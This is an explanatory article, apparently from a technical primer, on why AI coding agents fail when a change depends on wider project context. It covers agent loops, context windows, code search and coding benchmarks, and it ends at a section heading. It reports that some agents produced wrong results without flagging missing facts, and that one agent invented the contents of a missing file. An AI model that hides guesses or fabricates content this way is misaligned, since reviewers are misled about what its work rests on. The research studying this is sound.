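# Why AI coding agents fail on tasks that need wider project context

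## What does a coding agent know about a project when it starts work?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps to finish a task. A programmer types a request in ordinary language. The agent searches the project's files, changes some of them and runs the result, and some minutes later the programmer has a working change to review.

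That change can be wrong even when every line is correct. Another program may use the same data in a way that the edited lines do not show, or the team may have ruled out the obvious solution years ago for a good reason. An agent starts each task with very little of this project context, which is the information that a correct change requires but that is not in the code being edited.

Much of the vocabulary comes from GitHub, the website where many teams keep their code. A repository holds all of a project's files and the history of every revision. An issue is a suggested improvement, a task or a question about the repository, with its own discussion thread. Bug reports are usually issues. To change the code, a programmer saves the work as one or more commits, each with a short message, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that others review before anyone merges it into the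 project. A patch is the change written as a list of lines to add and remove. A maintainer decides which changes a project accepts, though GitHub uses the title more loosely for anyone who manages a repository, sorts its issues and keeps its introductory files up to date.

### From the request to the patch

The model inside an agent only takes in text and produces text. The harness, the software around the model, does everything else and supplies the model's tools, instructions and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.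 This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

An invented example makes the cycle concrete. A company runs an online marketplace and pays its sellers every evening. Its repository contains several separate programs, called services, and one of them, the payments service, sends payment orders to the bank. Someone opens an issue with the title "Retry failed payments" and two sentences of explanation: some payments fail because the bank's server does not answer in time, and the system should try them again the next morning. An agent might handle it like this:

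1. The harness places the text of the issue in the prompt, after its own standing instructions.
2. The model requests a search for the word "payment". The list of matching files and lines joins the prompt.
3. The model requests the most promising files, and their text joins the prompt too. One of them contains the function that sends an order to the bank and marks it as failed if no answer comes.
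4. The model writes a new job that runs every morning, collects the failed payments and calls that function again. It also writes a test, a small program that checks whether the job does what it should.
5. The harness runs the tests of the payments service. One fails over a mistake in a date, the error message joins the prompt, and the model corrects the line.
6. All the tests pass. The model writes a closing message and the programmer gets control back.

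Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same process into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that these phases blend together. At every step, the model has only its training and the text accumulated in the prompt.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are chunks of roughly a word or less. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, most of the company's current models can work with a million tokens. The repositories behind SWE-bench, a benchmark described below, average 438,000 lines of code without their tests. At about ten tokens a line, that is more than four million tokens, so an agent cannot read a whole project of that size first. It has to use file names and search results to choose which files to open, before it has seen what is in them.

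An agent can also lose information during a long task. It can make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes, and each search result and error message takes up room in its context window. When the window is nearly full, both Codex and Claude Code compact the conversation, which means that they replace it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Claude Code then re-reads up to five of the files that the agent had read or edited, choosing the most recently modified, but for a file of more than 5,000 tokens it restores only a reference to the file's location. So an agent that read a large file early in a task may later have only a summary of its contents.

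### What is there before the first search

A coding agent starts with some knowledge from its model's training, including common programming languages, popular libraries and general engineering advice. The model may also have learned the code of famous open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that tested models from three companies could each reproduce from memory either the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some of the benchmark's tasks. In one task on Django, a widely used web framework, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows it recalling that parameter from a later version of Django.

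A model can't recall a company's private payments code from training. Even for public projects, recall is an unreliable basis for an edit, because the programmer's copy may be older or newer than the one the model saw. In *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey of 133 studies, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) say knowledge from training may be incomplete, out of date or mismatched with the repository.

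The harness adds material before the user's first message. Codex inserts a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the names of the current folder and command-line program. Claude Code loads the names of available tools, short descriptions of optional skills, notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions, and, if the project has one, a context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that describes the project for agents. Apart from the notes and the context file, this material covers how the agent should operate. It includes almost nothing about what the project does or the reasons for its design, and no source code.

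In the payments example, the agent begins with a good general idea of how payment systems work. A well-trained model may well recognise that sending a payment twice is dangerous, and attach a unique reference number to each order so that the bank can spot a duplicate. But the model won't have learned from training whether this particular bank checks reference numbers, because that is a fact about the project.

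A coding agent loses most of what it gathered about a project when the session ends. Each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, without the earlier conversation. The harness keeps a transcript on disk, and the user can choose to resume the old session. The agent can also write itself notes, of which the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, load at the start of the next session. Otherwise, only the edited files and commit messages remain. An engineer who spent a day working on the payments service would bring some understanding of it to the next task, but an agent that took no notes would have to search the code for it again.

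### Where the missing information lies

Chen and colleagues list the places where a project's constraints can be found: code structure, dependencies between components, tests, documentation, issue discussions, pull requests, records of the program running, and development history. For an agent, it is more useful to sort constraints by how hard they are to get at: they can be elsewhere in the code, in records outside the code, or only in people's heads. The request to retry failed payments involves all three kinds.

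An agent may not know about relevant code elsewhere in the project. Whenever the payments service sends an order, it also publishes a message to the company's other services, whether or not the bank answers. The bookkeeping service receives the message and subtracts the amount from what the company owes the seller. Its programmers assumed that each payment would be sent only once, so they included no check for repeats. Suppose the company owes a seller 300 euros and the bank does not answer. The first attempt brings the balance to zero, then the agent's new morning job sends the order again and brings it to minus 300, as if the seller owed the company money. The agent's tests still pass because the payments service's tests never start the bookkeeping service. Searching for the message's name would quickly turn up the bookkeeping code, but the agent would need a reason to run that search.

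Tickets, reviews, chat threads and commit messages often hold reasons that the code doesn't show. Three years earlier, a programmer at the company had proposed automatic payment retries in a pull request. A reviewer objected that when this bank's server fails to answer, the payment has often gone through and only the reply was lost. The bank also ignores reference numbers, so a second order moves the money again. The team closed the pull request and agreed that somebody would check the bank statement before resending anything. Today's code has no retry, and an agent that reads only the code can't tell whether the team rejected the feature or never got round to it.

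The reviewer's explanation is part of the project's design intent, meaning the reasons and rules behind how it is built, whether or not they are written down. This intent is easily lost. *Lore* (2026), which proposes storing such reasons in commit messages, points out that a commit preserves the final change to the code but not the rejected alternatives or the constraints that ruled them out. It calls this missing information the "Decision Shadow". The retry proposal left even less of a record, because a pull request that nobody merges adds no commit to the project's main history. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (2026) traces a line of research to the same problem, that developers often settle important design decisions in informal discussion and never document them.

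Records also differ in how easily an agent can reach them. The commit history normally comes with the repository, so the agent can search it with a single command. Review comments are stored on GitHub's servers, tickets in a tracking system and chat in an application such as Slack, and the agent can read them only if someone has given it access.

Some of what a coding agent needs to know is only in people's heads. The finance team tops up the payout account to 200,000 euros each morning and treats that sum as the most that can leave in a day. Nobody has written the rule down, because payments to sellers usually total about 150,000 euros a day and no programmer has needed the figure. Then one Monday, 90,000 euros of payments fail at the bank. On Tuesday the agent's job resends them in the morning, and the usual 150,000 euros are due in the evening. The total is 240,000 euros, 40,000 more than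 the account holds.

This is tacit knowledge, which people have from working on a project but have not put into words. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said it was a harder problem than finding and compressing existing material, because much of what their agents needed to know was available only by talking to somebody. "Some context simply is not in the code", one said. Tacit knowledge also tends to be unevenly spread. *Rasoi* (2026), a study of using diagrams to review agents' changes, describes teams in which a few people understand the codebase as a whole. An agent could not find the finance team's limit by searching. It would have to ask, and nothing in the issue suggests that it needs to.

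A fact can move between these places. If the head of finance types the limit into the issue, it becomes a record. If a programmer then adds a check that stops payouts at 200,000 euros, the limit is in the code, where the agent's first search would probably have found it. Much of what teams do to help agents is moving facts in this direction. Research on agents has so far concentrated on the facts that are easiest for them to reach. Chen and colleagues found that current systems rely mainly on existing code and development tools, that the use of project history is growing, and that knowledge of design and architecture remains comparatively unexplored.

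### How benchmarks score a patch

Most of the numbers people quote about coding agents come from repository-level benchmarks, which give an agent a whole project instead of a self-contained puzzle. The standard method comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), in which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built tasks from work that human developers had already done. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. After they discarded the cases that would not install and run properly, 2,294 tasks remained.

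For each task, the agent receives the text of an issue and the repository as it was just before developers fixed that issue, and it has to produce a patch. Jimenez and colleagues split the developers' pull request into the gold patch, which is the change the developers merged, and the tests that came with it. They ran those tests before and after applying the gold patch. A test that fails before the change and passes after it is a fail-to-pass test, and it shows whether the agent solved the problem in the issue. A test that passes both times is a pass-to-pass test, and it shows whether the agent broke something that used to work. The agent sees neither set of grading tests.

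Write *F* for a task's fail-to-pass tests and *P* for its pass-to-pass tests. The scoring rule is then:

resolved = 1 if every test in *F* and every test in *P* passes with the agent's patch in place; otherwise resolved = 0

resolve rate = number of resolved tasks ÷ number of all tasks

A test that does not run at all counts as a failure. The median SWE-bench task has 1 fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Here are three patches for three different tasks of that size:

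| Patch | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | Share of tests passed | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug and breaks nothing | 1 of 1 | 51 of 51 | 100% | 1 |
| Fixes the bug and breaks one older feature | 1 of 1 | 50 of 51 | 98% | 0 |
| Has no effect | 0 of 1 | 51 of 51 | 98% | 0 |

The resolve rate is 1 in 3, or 33%. The rule has to be this strict because a patch that does nothing (last row) passes 98% of the tests, the same share as a nearly perfect fix, so an average over tests would reveal very little. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) also keeps the strict rule, because counting an attempt as unsuccessful if it fails a single test reveals subtle failures as well as obvious ones.

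The method suits information found elsewhere in the code but largely excludes information from outside it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research group runs a human-checked selection of these tasks. To stop the agent from looking up the answer, the group gives it no network access and deletes all project history later than the issue. As a result, the agent can read earlier commits but cannot open an old review on GitHub or ask a colleague.

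If the payments issue were a SWE-bench task, the result would depend on the developers' tests. If they had merged a version that checks the bank statement before resending, and had tested that check, the agent's patch would fail on a requirement that the issue never mentions. If they had tested only that a failed payment goes out again, the same patch could count as resolved even though it paid sellers twice. The bookkeeping error could also go undetected, because SWE-bench takes its tests only from the test files that the original pull request edited. A score therefore reflects missing context only where the developers wrote a test that depends on it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, are broken, partly because some tests demand things that nobody could reasonably infer.

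In 2023 the best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. On the human-checked selection, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists the top three models at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% on September 1, 2026. These scores are too high to separate leading models, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new releases. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement of an old repository, a request in plain language and a set of tests, with 163 newer tasks from Python and Java projects. Zhou, Chong and colleagues also used each task's development record to list what the request had left unsaid, and found an average of between four and five such points per task.

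## Do agents find the code a change depends on?

The agent in the payments example never opened the bookkeeping code that its change breaks, although one more search would have found it. Several research groups have measured how often agents miss code like this by comparing the code an agent reads with the code a correct change requires. Agents reach most of the files they need, but they often miss relevant lines inside those files, and many stop once they have fixed the first place that looks wrong.

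### How an agent searches a repository

Agents that use a command line mainly search for code by matching text. A program such as grep lists every line that contains a given word, so the results depend on the agent guessing the right word. Suppose the payments service publishes a message named PayoutSent. The bookkeeping code that receives it may contain "payout", "seller" and "balance" but never "payment", so a search for "payment" would miss it. The same search might also match thousands of other lines at a payments company, and the agent has to pick a few of them by their file names.

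An agent can recover from a bad guess by following imports. In most programming languages a file has to name the other files whose code it uses, so an agent can trace a function to everything it calls, or list every file that calls it. This doesn't work when two parts of a project interact without an import. The bookkeeping service, for example, only listens for a message and imports nothing from the payments service. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* that tests and written rules also connect files that don't import each other.

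Retrieval by similarity uses an index built in advance. A program cuts the repository into short chunks, and a model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that chunks about similar things get similar numbers. The harness converts the agent's query in the same way and returns the closest chunks. A query about sending sellers their money could find the payout code even if the code uses different words. But the code that a change will break may not resemble the request. The issue is about a bank that does not answer, while the code at risk subtracts one number from another. The results also arrive as a flat list of snippets that doesn't show how they fit together. *RepoNav* (2026) contrasts this weakness with that of command-line search, which gives the agent the real files but leaves it to work out the structure from printed output.

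Searching repeatedly, using the results of each search to guide the next, helps agents find the right files. On 105 issues, agents running Anthropic's small Haiku model identified the files to change more accurately than four published file-finding tools that used the same model, according to *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026).

All these methods rely on cues found in tidy code, such as a file name that matches the bug report. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed some of these cues from the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked selection from SWE-bench, without changing how the programs behave. They routed imports through a chain of four intermediate files, renamed the file that needed fixing and put near-copies beside it, and moved constants into separate data files. Across eight models, the average resolve rate fell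 from 66.8% to 49.8%, and agents opened 13.2 files per task instead of 4.8. Real projects are not deliberately arranged to mislead readers, so the loss in everyday work is probably smaller. But the original tasks require little searching, since GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of those it solved.

### Measuring what an agent has read

Recall is the share of the needed passages that the agent read. Precision is the share of the passages it read that were needed. Suppose a safe payment retry depends on eight passages of code. The agent reads 20 passages, and six of them are among the eight:

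recall = 6 needed passages read ÷ 8 needed passages = 75%

precision = 6 needed passages read ÷ 20 passages read = 30%

An agent that read the entire repository would have perfect recall but precision close to zero, so describing a search requires both numbers. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. The 14 unneeded passages waste some time and money, but if one of the two missed passages is the bookkeeping code, sellers end up with wrong balances.

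To calculate either number, someone has to decide which passages a task needs. For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers did this by hand for 1,136 tasks, chosen for their difficulty, from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. They traced the code that each gold patch depends on, then checked their selection by giving a model such as GPT-5 only those passages and several attempts at the task. If any attempt passed the tests, a second developer cut whatever seemed unnecessary. The final selections average four files and about 460 lines per task. For 82 tasks with two different correct patches, the selections overlapped by 95%, so they depend little on which solution the project merged.

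Four models from 2025 then worked on 500 of the tasks through the same simple harness, which lets a model search and read with ordinary shell commands:

| Model | Recall of needed lines | Precision | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.6% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.8% | 37.4% | 53.0% |
| Devstral 2 | 40.4% | 48.5% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3% | 52.9% | 36.4% |

The two models that found more of the needed lines also solved more tasks, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than GPT-5 with slightly lower recall and better precision. A more complex harness made little difference. With GPT-5, five harnesses solved between 45% and 51% of the tasks, and none of the four complex ones found a larger share of the needed lines than the plain shell.

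Agents also do not always use the code they open. *ContextBench* required each agent to declare, before submitting its patch, which code it considered essential, and compared that list with everything the agent had opened. The drop from opened code to listed code was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 0 would mean no loss, and about 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2. The measure is rough because an agent may rely on a passage that it forgets to list, but a gap this wide suggests that the weaker models often opened the right code but did not use it.

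In *SWE-Explore*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer models and based their standard on successful runs instead of human judgement. They collected 848 issues that strong agents had solved at least twice and, for each issue, kept the lines that all the successful runs had read. They then had a model add a few other lines that seemed essential, and audited the result by hand. An average task needed 4.3 files, while the project's own patch changed 1.4, so most of the files an agent has to find are ones it should read but not change.

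Each tool had to name the five most relevant regions of code for an issue. Claude Code, Codex and three other general agents, all running GPT-5.4, named 64% to 68% of the needed files, but their regions covered only 14% to 19% of the needed lines. One-off lookups by keyword or embedding found only 8% to 14% of the files. The line figures are lower than those in ContextBench partly because the lines counted as needed are those that every successful run displayed. Agents tend to print long stretches of a file, so these lines, which average 1,578 per task, probably include some that no run needed. Still, CoSIL, a research tool that repeatedly searches a graph of the code, covered 79% of them under the same limit of five regions, though it found only 54% of the files.

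Zhang and colleagues then had the same agent write patches for 150 tasks, showing it only the chosen regions of each repository. It solved 60% of the tasks when given exactly the needed lines, 59% with the regions from CoSIL, 50% with those from Codex, 48% with those from Claude Code, and 5% with random code. General agents therefore solve fewer tasks when they read too narrowly, but a fifth of the needed lines is often enough.

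### How much context an edit needs

Missing code does more harm than extra code. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent only some of the code regions it needed. On the easier tasks, its resolve rate stayed low until it had between half and three quarters of them, then rose sharply. When they replaced the missing regions with random code from the same repository, the results hardly changed as long as the agent had at least three quarters of what it needed. Results on the harder tasks changed little in either case, presumably because the agent could not have solved many of them with any amount of context.

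*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, July 2026) tried to find the minimum context a model needs when it is given the right files. The study used 70 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose gold patches change more than one file. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one attempt per task and could not run tests. It solved 19 tasks when given the complete files, 23 when given only the functions that needed editing plus an outline of the rest of each file, and 25 when given those functions without the outline. The complete files used about 93,700 tokens of context per solved task, and the functions alone used about 19,300.

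The differences in solved tasks are too small to rank the three versions, because the outcome changed on 6 of the 70 tasks when Sam-Bodden repeated one of the conditions with identical prompts. The shortened versions also gave the model a large hint by showing where to make the edit. All the material came from files that the gold patch changes, so the study supports leaving out the rest of those files, but doesn't show whether an agent can ignore other files, such as the bookkeeping service. The model did much worse when an English summary replaced the code. Of 45 questions about how certain pieces of code behave, it answered 27 correctly from the code and 4 from a summary, whether a large or a small model had written the summary.

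Mohammadi and colleagues offer a way to think about which code matters. At the moment of an edit, each fact that the edit requires is either in the context window, or in the model's memory from training, or in neither. They call the number in neither the edit's coherence debt:

coherence debt = number of required facts that are neither in the context window nor in the model's memory

Suppose the morning retry job depends on five facts. The agent has read two in the code: how to call the sending function and how the project stores dates. The model learned a third in training, that a request may have succeeded even if no answer came back. The other two are that this bank ignores reference numbers and that the bookkeeping service subtracts the amount again for every message. Neither is in the context window or in memory, so the debt is two facts.

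Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether it matters that a fact is available at all, or how far it sits from the edit in the text that the model reads. In their artificial tasks, eight separate pieces of work each depended on one secret value in another file, with four tests for each piece. When the researchers removed the values one group at a time, the agents lost the tests that depended on them and no others:

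| Values removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

When the values were left in and their distance from the edit was varied, agents succeeded as often with a value 128,000 characters away as with one right beside it. In a further test, the agent was given 16 rules once, followed by up to 96 unrelated jobs. It kept to every rule over roughly 140,000 tokens.

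At least for facts of this kind, the outcome depended on whether the fact was available, not on how far away it was. But copying a value or obeying a stated rule is about the simplest use an agent can make of a fact, and 128,000 characters is only about 32,000 tokens, a small part of a million-token window. Success was also close to perfect at every distance, so the experiment can rule out a large effect of distance but not a small one.

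Agents seldom stop when a fact is missing. When all eight values were missing, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus model reported the problem in 8 of 8 runs. With Sonnet it did so in 2 of 8. Codex with GPT-5 never did, and produced a wrong result each time with no sign of doubt. With Anthropic's Haiku, the agent sometimes created the missing file and made up its contents. A programmer reviewing such a change sees finished work and has to find out independently that part of it is based on a guess.

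Even when an agent has every relevant fact in its context window, those facts can conflict. Mohammadi and colleagues put a written coding standard in a repository whose working code did the opposite, and in all 39 runs the agents followed the document, even where it prescribed the worse practice. Agents wrote the better version every time when the standard matched the good code, in 33% of decisions when there was no standard, and never when the standard was outdated.

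### The right files and the wrong scope

In a 2026 article published by the CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes, an engineer describes testing Claude Opus 4.6 on nine Kubernetes bugs that human contributors were still fixing. Kubernetes is a large, widely used system for running programs across many servers. For each bug, the agent received the text of the issue and had five minutes. In one setup it could only query a search index that combined keywords with embeddings, in another it had a full copy of the code and ordinary command-line tools, and in the third it had both. The agent often found the right code but fixed only part of the problem, although the engineer had expected that finding the right code would lead to the right fix.

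One bug was in the order in which the system lists containers, the packaged programs it runs. The project sorted them in two places, and the agent that relied on the index corrected only one. On a networking bug in the Windows version, all three setups repaired the central fault but left out necessary changes in the code that connects to it. A third bug required a function to pass a particular error up to its caller, and the caller to handle that error without failing. Every agent made the function suppress the error instead, which hides the symptom and means the caller doesn't receive information it should have. The two setups with a copy of the code also found an existing partial fix and stopped there.

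Better searching made some difference. On a bug about downloading program images, requiring the agent to search the index led it to the layer that decides on permissions, and to a sounder fix. When the index was optional, the agent usually skipped it if the issue mentioned a file name. All the setups did well where the issue named the exact file, function and expected behaviour. The test covered only nine bugs, and the article gives running times and token counts but no grades for individual patches, so it is more useful as a set of examples than as a measurement. The five-minute limit may also have cut some searches short.

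In these failures, the agent confined its work to the place where the bug appeared. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests whether a tool, given one change, can name the other files that the change affects. Asking which other files its change affected would have led the payments agent to the bookkeeping service.

### Changes that span several repositories

Many companies keep their services in separate repositories, so the code that a change depends on may be outside the folder the agent is searching. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 171 real tasks that each require changes in at least two repositories. In one task, two programs handle a user's login. Logins failed because the first program merged several cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in, into a single line. The fix has to make the first program keep the cookies as a list and the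 second send them one by one. The researchers tested every combination of old and new versions for each task and kept the task only if the combination with all the changes was the only one that worked.

GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 58.5% of the tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 52.6%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.3%, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 45.0% and GLM-5.3 Flash 43.9%. Chen, Shi and colleagues read failed runs and assigned each a main cause. The most common cause for all five models was that the changed repositories no longer worked together, for example because one sent data in a form that the other did not accept. This caused 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, 41.2% of Claude's, 40.7% of GLM's and 29.2% of DeepSeek's. Unfinished work was the second most common cause for Claude, at 29.4%, and caused about a quarter of DeepSeek's and GLM's failures. DeepSeek's failures were more varied, with 18.8% breaking something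 that used to work and 14.6% mishandling unusual inputs.

Coordination explains only part of the difficulty. When the researchers left both repositories in place but asked for changes to just one, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 58.5% to 64.6% and DeepSeek's from 52.6% to 61.8%. Both models still failed more than a third of the tasks. The tests were also easier than real work can be, because every agent started with exactly the repositories it needed. An agent at a company with 300 repositories would first have to work out which of them use the code it is changing.

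Some of the code a change depends on is outside the project, and an agent with web access can search for it. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps on 500 tasks that need outside knowledge or unusually broad changes, such as moving a project to a new version of a library. Pages that would reveal the original fix were blocked. Web search raised the average scores of seven of the eight models, but by less than three points each. Across the 32 combinations of model and task type, scores rose in 20 and fell in 10. Codex with GPT-5.4 gained more, going from 48.5 to 56.7, when the prompt told the agent to make search part of its routine.

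Three cases show how a search can lead an agent astray:

- For Siphon, a library for downloading weather data, the agent found general documentation when it needed the source code behind it. It settled on one reading of an ambiguous description, and the resulting code was fragile.
- For behave-django, a testing tool, it looked up advice for a newer version of the Django framework than the project supported, and applied a pattern that did not work with the old one.
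- For validate-pyproject, which checks the configuration files of Python projects, the search terms had other meanings elsewhere and brought back pages on unrelated subjects. The agent fell back on a generic solution that interfered with the tests.

In the Django case, the information may have been correct for a project on a different version. The agent could have checked the installed version with one command.

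### Code that the model remembers

On a public project, a model can fill some of the gaps with what it remembers. OpenAI found its own and other companies' models reproducing fixes from memory. A model may also remember where things are in Django and know which file to open without searching. Good results on public projects may therefore overstate an agent's ability.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests whether agents rely on memory of the code by disguising the repositories of SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. The resolve rate fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and more than four fifths of the agents' additional actions went into exploring and locating code. Some of the loss may come from the disguise making the code harder for anybody to search. Mohammadi and colleagues found another sign of memory. They scored how many of the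 files connected to an edit the agent had recently read. Among 122 SWE-bench runs, that score predicted success no better than chance, as would be expected if the models already knew much of what they skipped. The researchers add that their score may be a poor guide to which files mattered.

Private code is harder to study because a benchmark that others can rerun has to publish its code. Invented code is a reasonable substitute, since no model can have seen it. Mohammadi and colleagues invented four libraries and asked models to update programs that used them. Each task had 12 requirements. Without access to the libraries' rules, none of the 154 attempts met any requirement. With the rules and the source files in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine.

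Memory can even mislead a model. The same researchers renamed the functions in Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data. Without any files to work from, models passed 53 of 79 tests on the original and 24 on the renamed version. Another experiment varied the number of changed names. With ten new names, agents used the right one only 18% of the time and mixed the old and new names in 35% of cases. A company that maintains its own altered copy of a public library should expect that an agent may read the company's version and still write code for the public one.

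### Would a larger context window solve the problem?

If an agent could hold the entire project in its context window, it would not have to search, and recall would be 100% by definition. It would no longer fail to open a relevant file, or lose the file's contents when the harness shortens a long conversation. The evidence on distance also suggests that a fact can still be useful when a lot of text separates it from the edit.

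Size is still an obstacle. The average SWE-bench repository would fill a million-token window more than four times, and Kubernetes is even larger. Windows may grow, but each step of the agent loop sends the whole conversation to the model again. In the Kubernetes experiment, an agent with a copy of the code read 23,000 tokens of new material per bug and processed 189,000 in total, mostly repeats. Providers charge for this repeated text, though at a much lower rate.

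Filling the context window may also lower the quality of the work, although the evidence is thin. In small trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, irrelevant documents that an agent could skip did no harm. But when the files it had to edit contained irrelevant code, Claude Code succeeded in 1 of 6 runs and Codex in 2 of 6, compared with 2 of 3 for each in a lean repository. Sam-Bodden's model solved slightly fewer tasks with whole files than with only the relevant functions, but the gap could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues found that random code lowered the resolve rate by 7 to 9 points when the agent had none of the code it needed, but had little effect when the agent had most of that code.

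A bigger window does much less for an agent that has read the right code but not seen why it matters. The Kubernetes agents had the relevant files open and did not check what else had to change. In ContextBench, even the two strongest models left out some of the needed code they had already opened. If the whole payments repository were loaded, the agent would have the bookkeeping code in its window but would still have to connect a retry in one service with a subtraction in another. The window would not include the bank's habit of ignoring reference numbers, which is recorded in an old review and not in any file.

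The claim is therefore right about files that an agent never reads and mostly wrong about the rest. None of these studies ran the most direct test, in which one agent gets a whole mid-sized repository in its context window and another agent using the same model has to search for what it needs.

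## Can agents work out requirements that a task leaves unstated?

Even after reading all the right code, an agent still has to decide what its change should do, and few requests specify that fully. An unstated requirement is something a correct solution must do that the task description does not mention. Engineers meet such requirements all the time and work out most of them from the project itself. Agents are much less reliable at this, and on a benchmark designed to study the problem, missed requirements were the most common cause of failure. Benchmarks are also partly to blame, because their hidden tests sometimes check for behavior that nobody could have worked out.

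### How an engineer fills in a request

OpenRefine is a program for cleaning data. It imports tables from text files in which commas (CSV) or tabs (TSV) separate the columns. Its trimStrings setting controls whether the import removes spaces from the beginning and end of each cell. One task in SWE-RPG, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, comes from a bug report that TSV import removed these spaces even when trimStrings was off.

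The developers fixed the bug by adding two lines that stop Univocity, the library OpenRefine uses to read TSV files, from trimming spaces automatically. The request doesn't mention CSV files, but a correct fix has to leave CSV import unchanged.

An engineer could work this out from the neighbouring code. A single function reads both CSV and TSV files, with a separate branch for TSV. Its class is named SeparatorBasedImporter, which suggests that it handles files with any kind of separator. A change outside the TSV branch could therefore affect people who import CSV files.

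The project's tests also suggest that its developers care how every format treats spaces. The website Rust Digger hosts a copy of OpenRefine's tests for this importer, in which each whitespace test runs three times: with commas, with tabs, and with no separator specified, so that the program has to detect it. The copy may date from after the fix, but running the tests after an edit would reveal whether CSV import had changed.

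Compatibility also matters, because people already import CSV files with OpenRefine and some of them probably rely on how it treats spaces. Nobody had complained about CSV, so a careful engineer would leave the CSV import unchanged.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, give this kind of inference a formal definition. If *P* is the task description, the task's requirements are

Q(P) = Qₑ(P) ∪ Qᵢ(P)

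where Qₑ(P) contains the requirements that the description states, and Qᵢ(P) contains those that follow from the description together with the documented behaviour of the repository. Leaving CSV alone belongs to Qᵢ(P). In the payments example, so does keeping the sellers' balances right, at least if the bookkeeping code counts as documentation. The finance team's limit of 200,000 euros a day belongs to neither set. It is a real requirement, but an agent can't derive it from anything in the repository.

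### How SWE-RPG lists what a request leaves out

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether failing agents go wrong when they interpret the request, plan the change or write the code. To find out, they needed a list of everything each request had left out. They decided what belonged on the list by interviewing ten experienced engineers from Fortune Global 500 technology companies. They asked what the engineers need to know before they start, what they usually have to find out, and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. The interviews produced six categories of missing information and 57 sample questions with answers.

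The table shows how many unstated points of each kind an average SWE-RPG task contains. The sample questions are invented examples that apply the categories to the request to retry failed payments.

| Category | Points per task | A question of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 | Should the job also retry failed refunds? |
| Interfaces and protocols | 0.99 | What must a resent order look like for the bank to accept it? |
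| Technical context | 0.72 | Which tool does the project already use for scheduled jobs? |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | Does "failed" include payments that the bank refused? |
| Data-structure semantics | 0.54 | Does an empty "sent" date mean that the order never left? |
| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | In which folder do scheduled jobs belong? |

All this goes unsaid even though the average request is about 300 words long.

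Zhou and colleagues started with more than 2,000 pairs of an issue and the pull request that resolved it. They kept recent bug fixes and new features that no similar benchmark had used, then dropped projects they couldn't get to run and tasks with unstable tests. This left 163 tasks from 31 repositories, with 113 bug fixes and 50 new features. The average project has about 270,000 lines of code, and the average gold patch changes 57 lines.

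Agents running GPT-5.4 then drafted the reference answers. They read the issue, the repository and the merged pull request, and wrote questions and answers about important points the issue left open. Another agent checked each answer against the repository, the developers' patch and the plan for the task, and looked for answers that gave away implementation details. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed every answer.

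Each task also has a reference plan, with about two steps on average. The researchers checked each step by having a coding agent follow it and a model judge whether the resulting code did the same as the matching part of the developers' patch. They revised steps that failed. This check was stronger than the one applied to the question-and-answer pairs, and it means the plans are detailed enough for an agent to reproduce the developers' solution.

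### Where the agents went wrong

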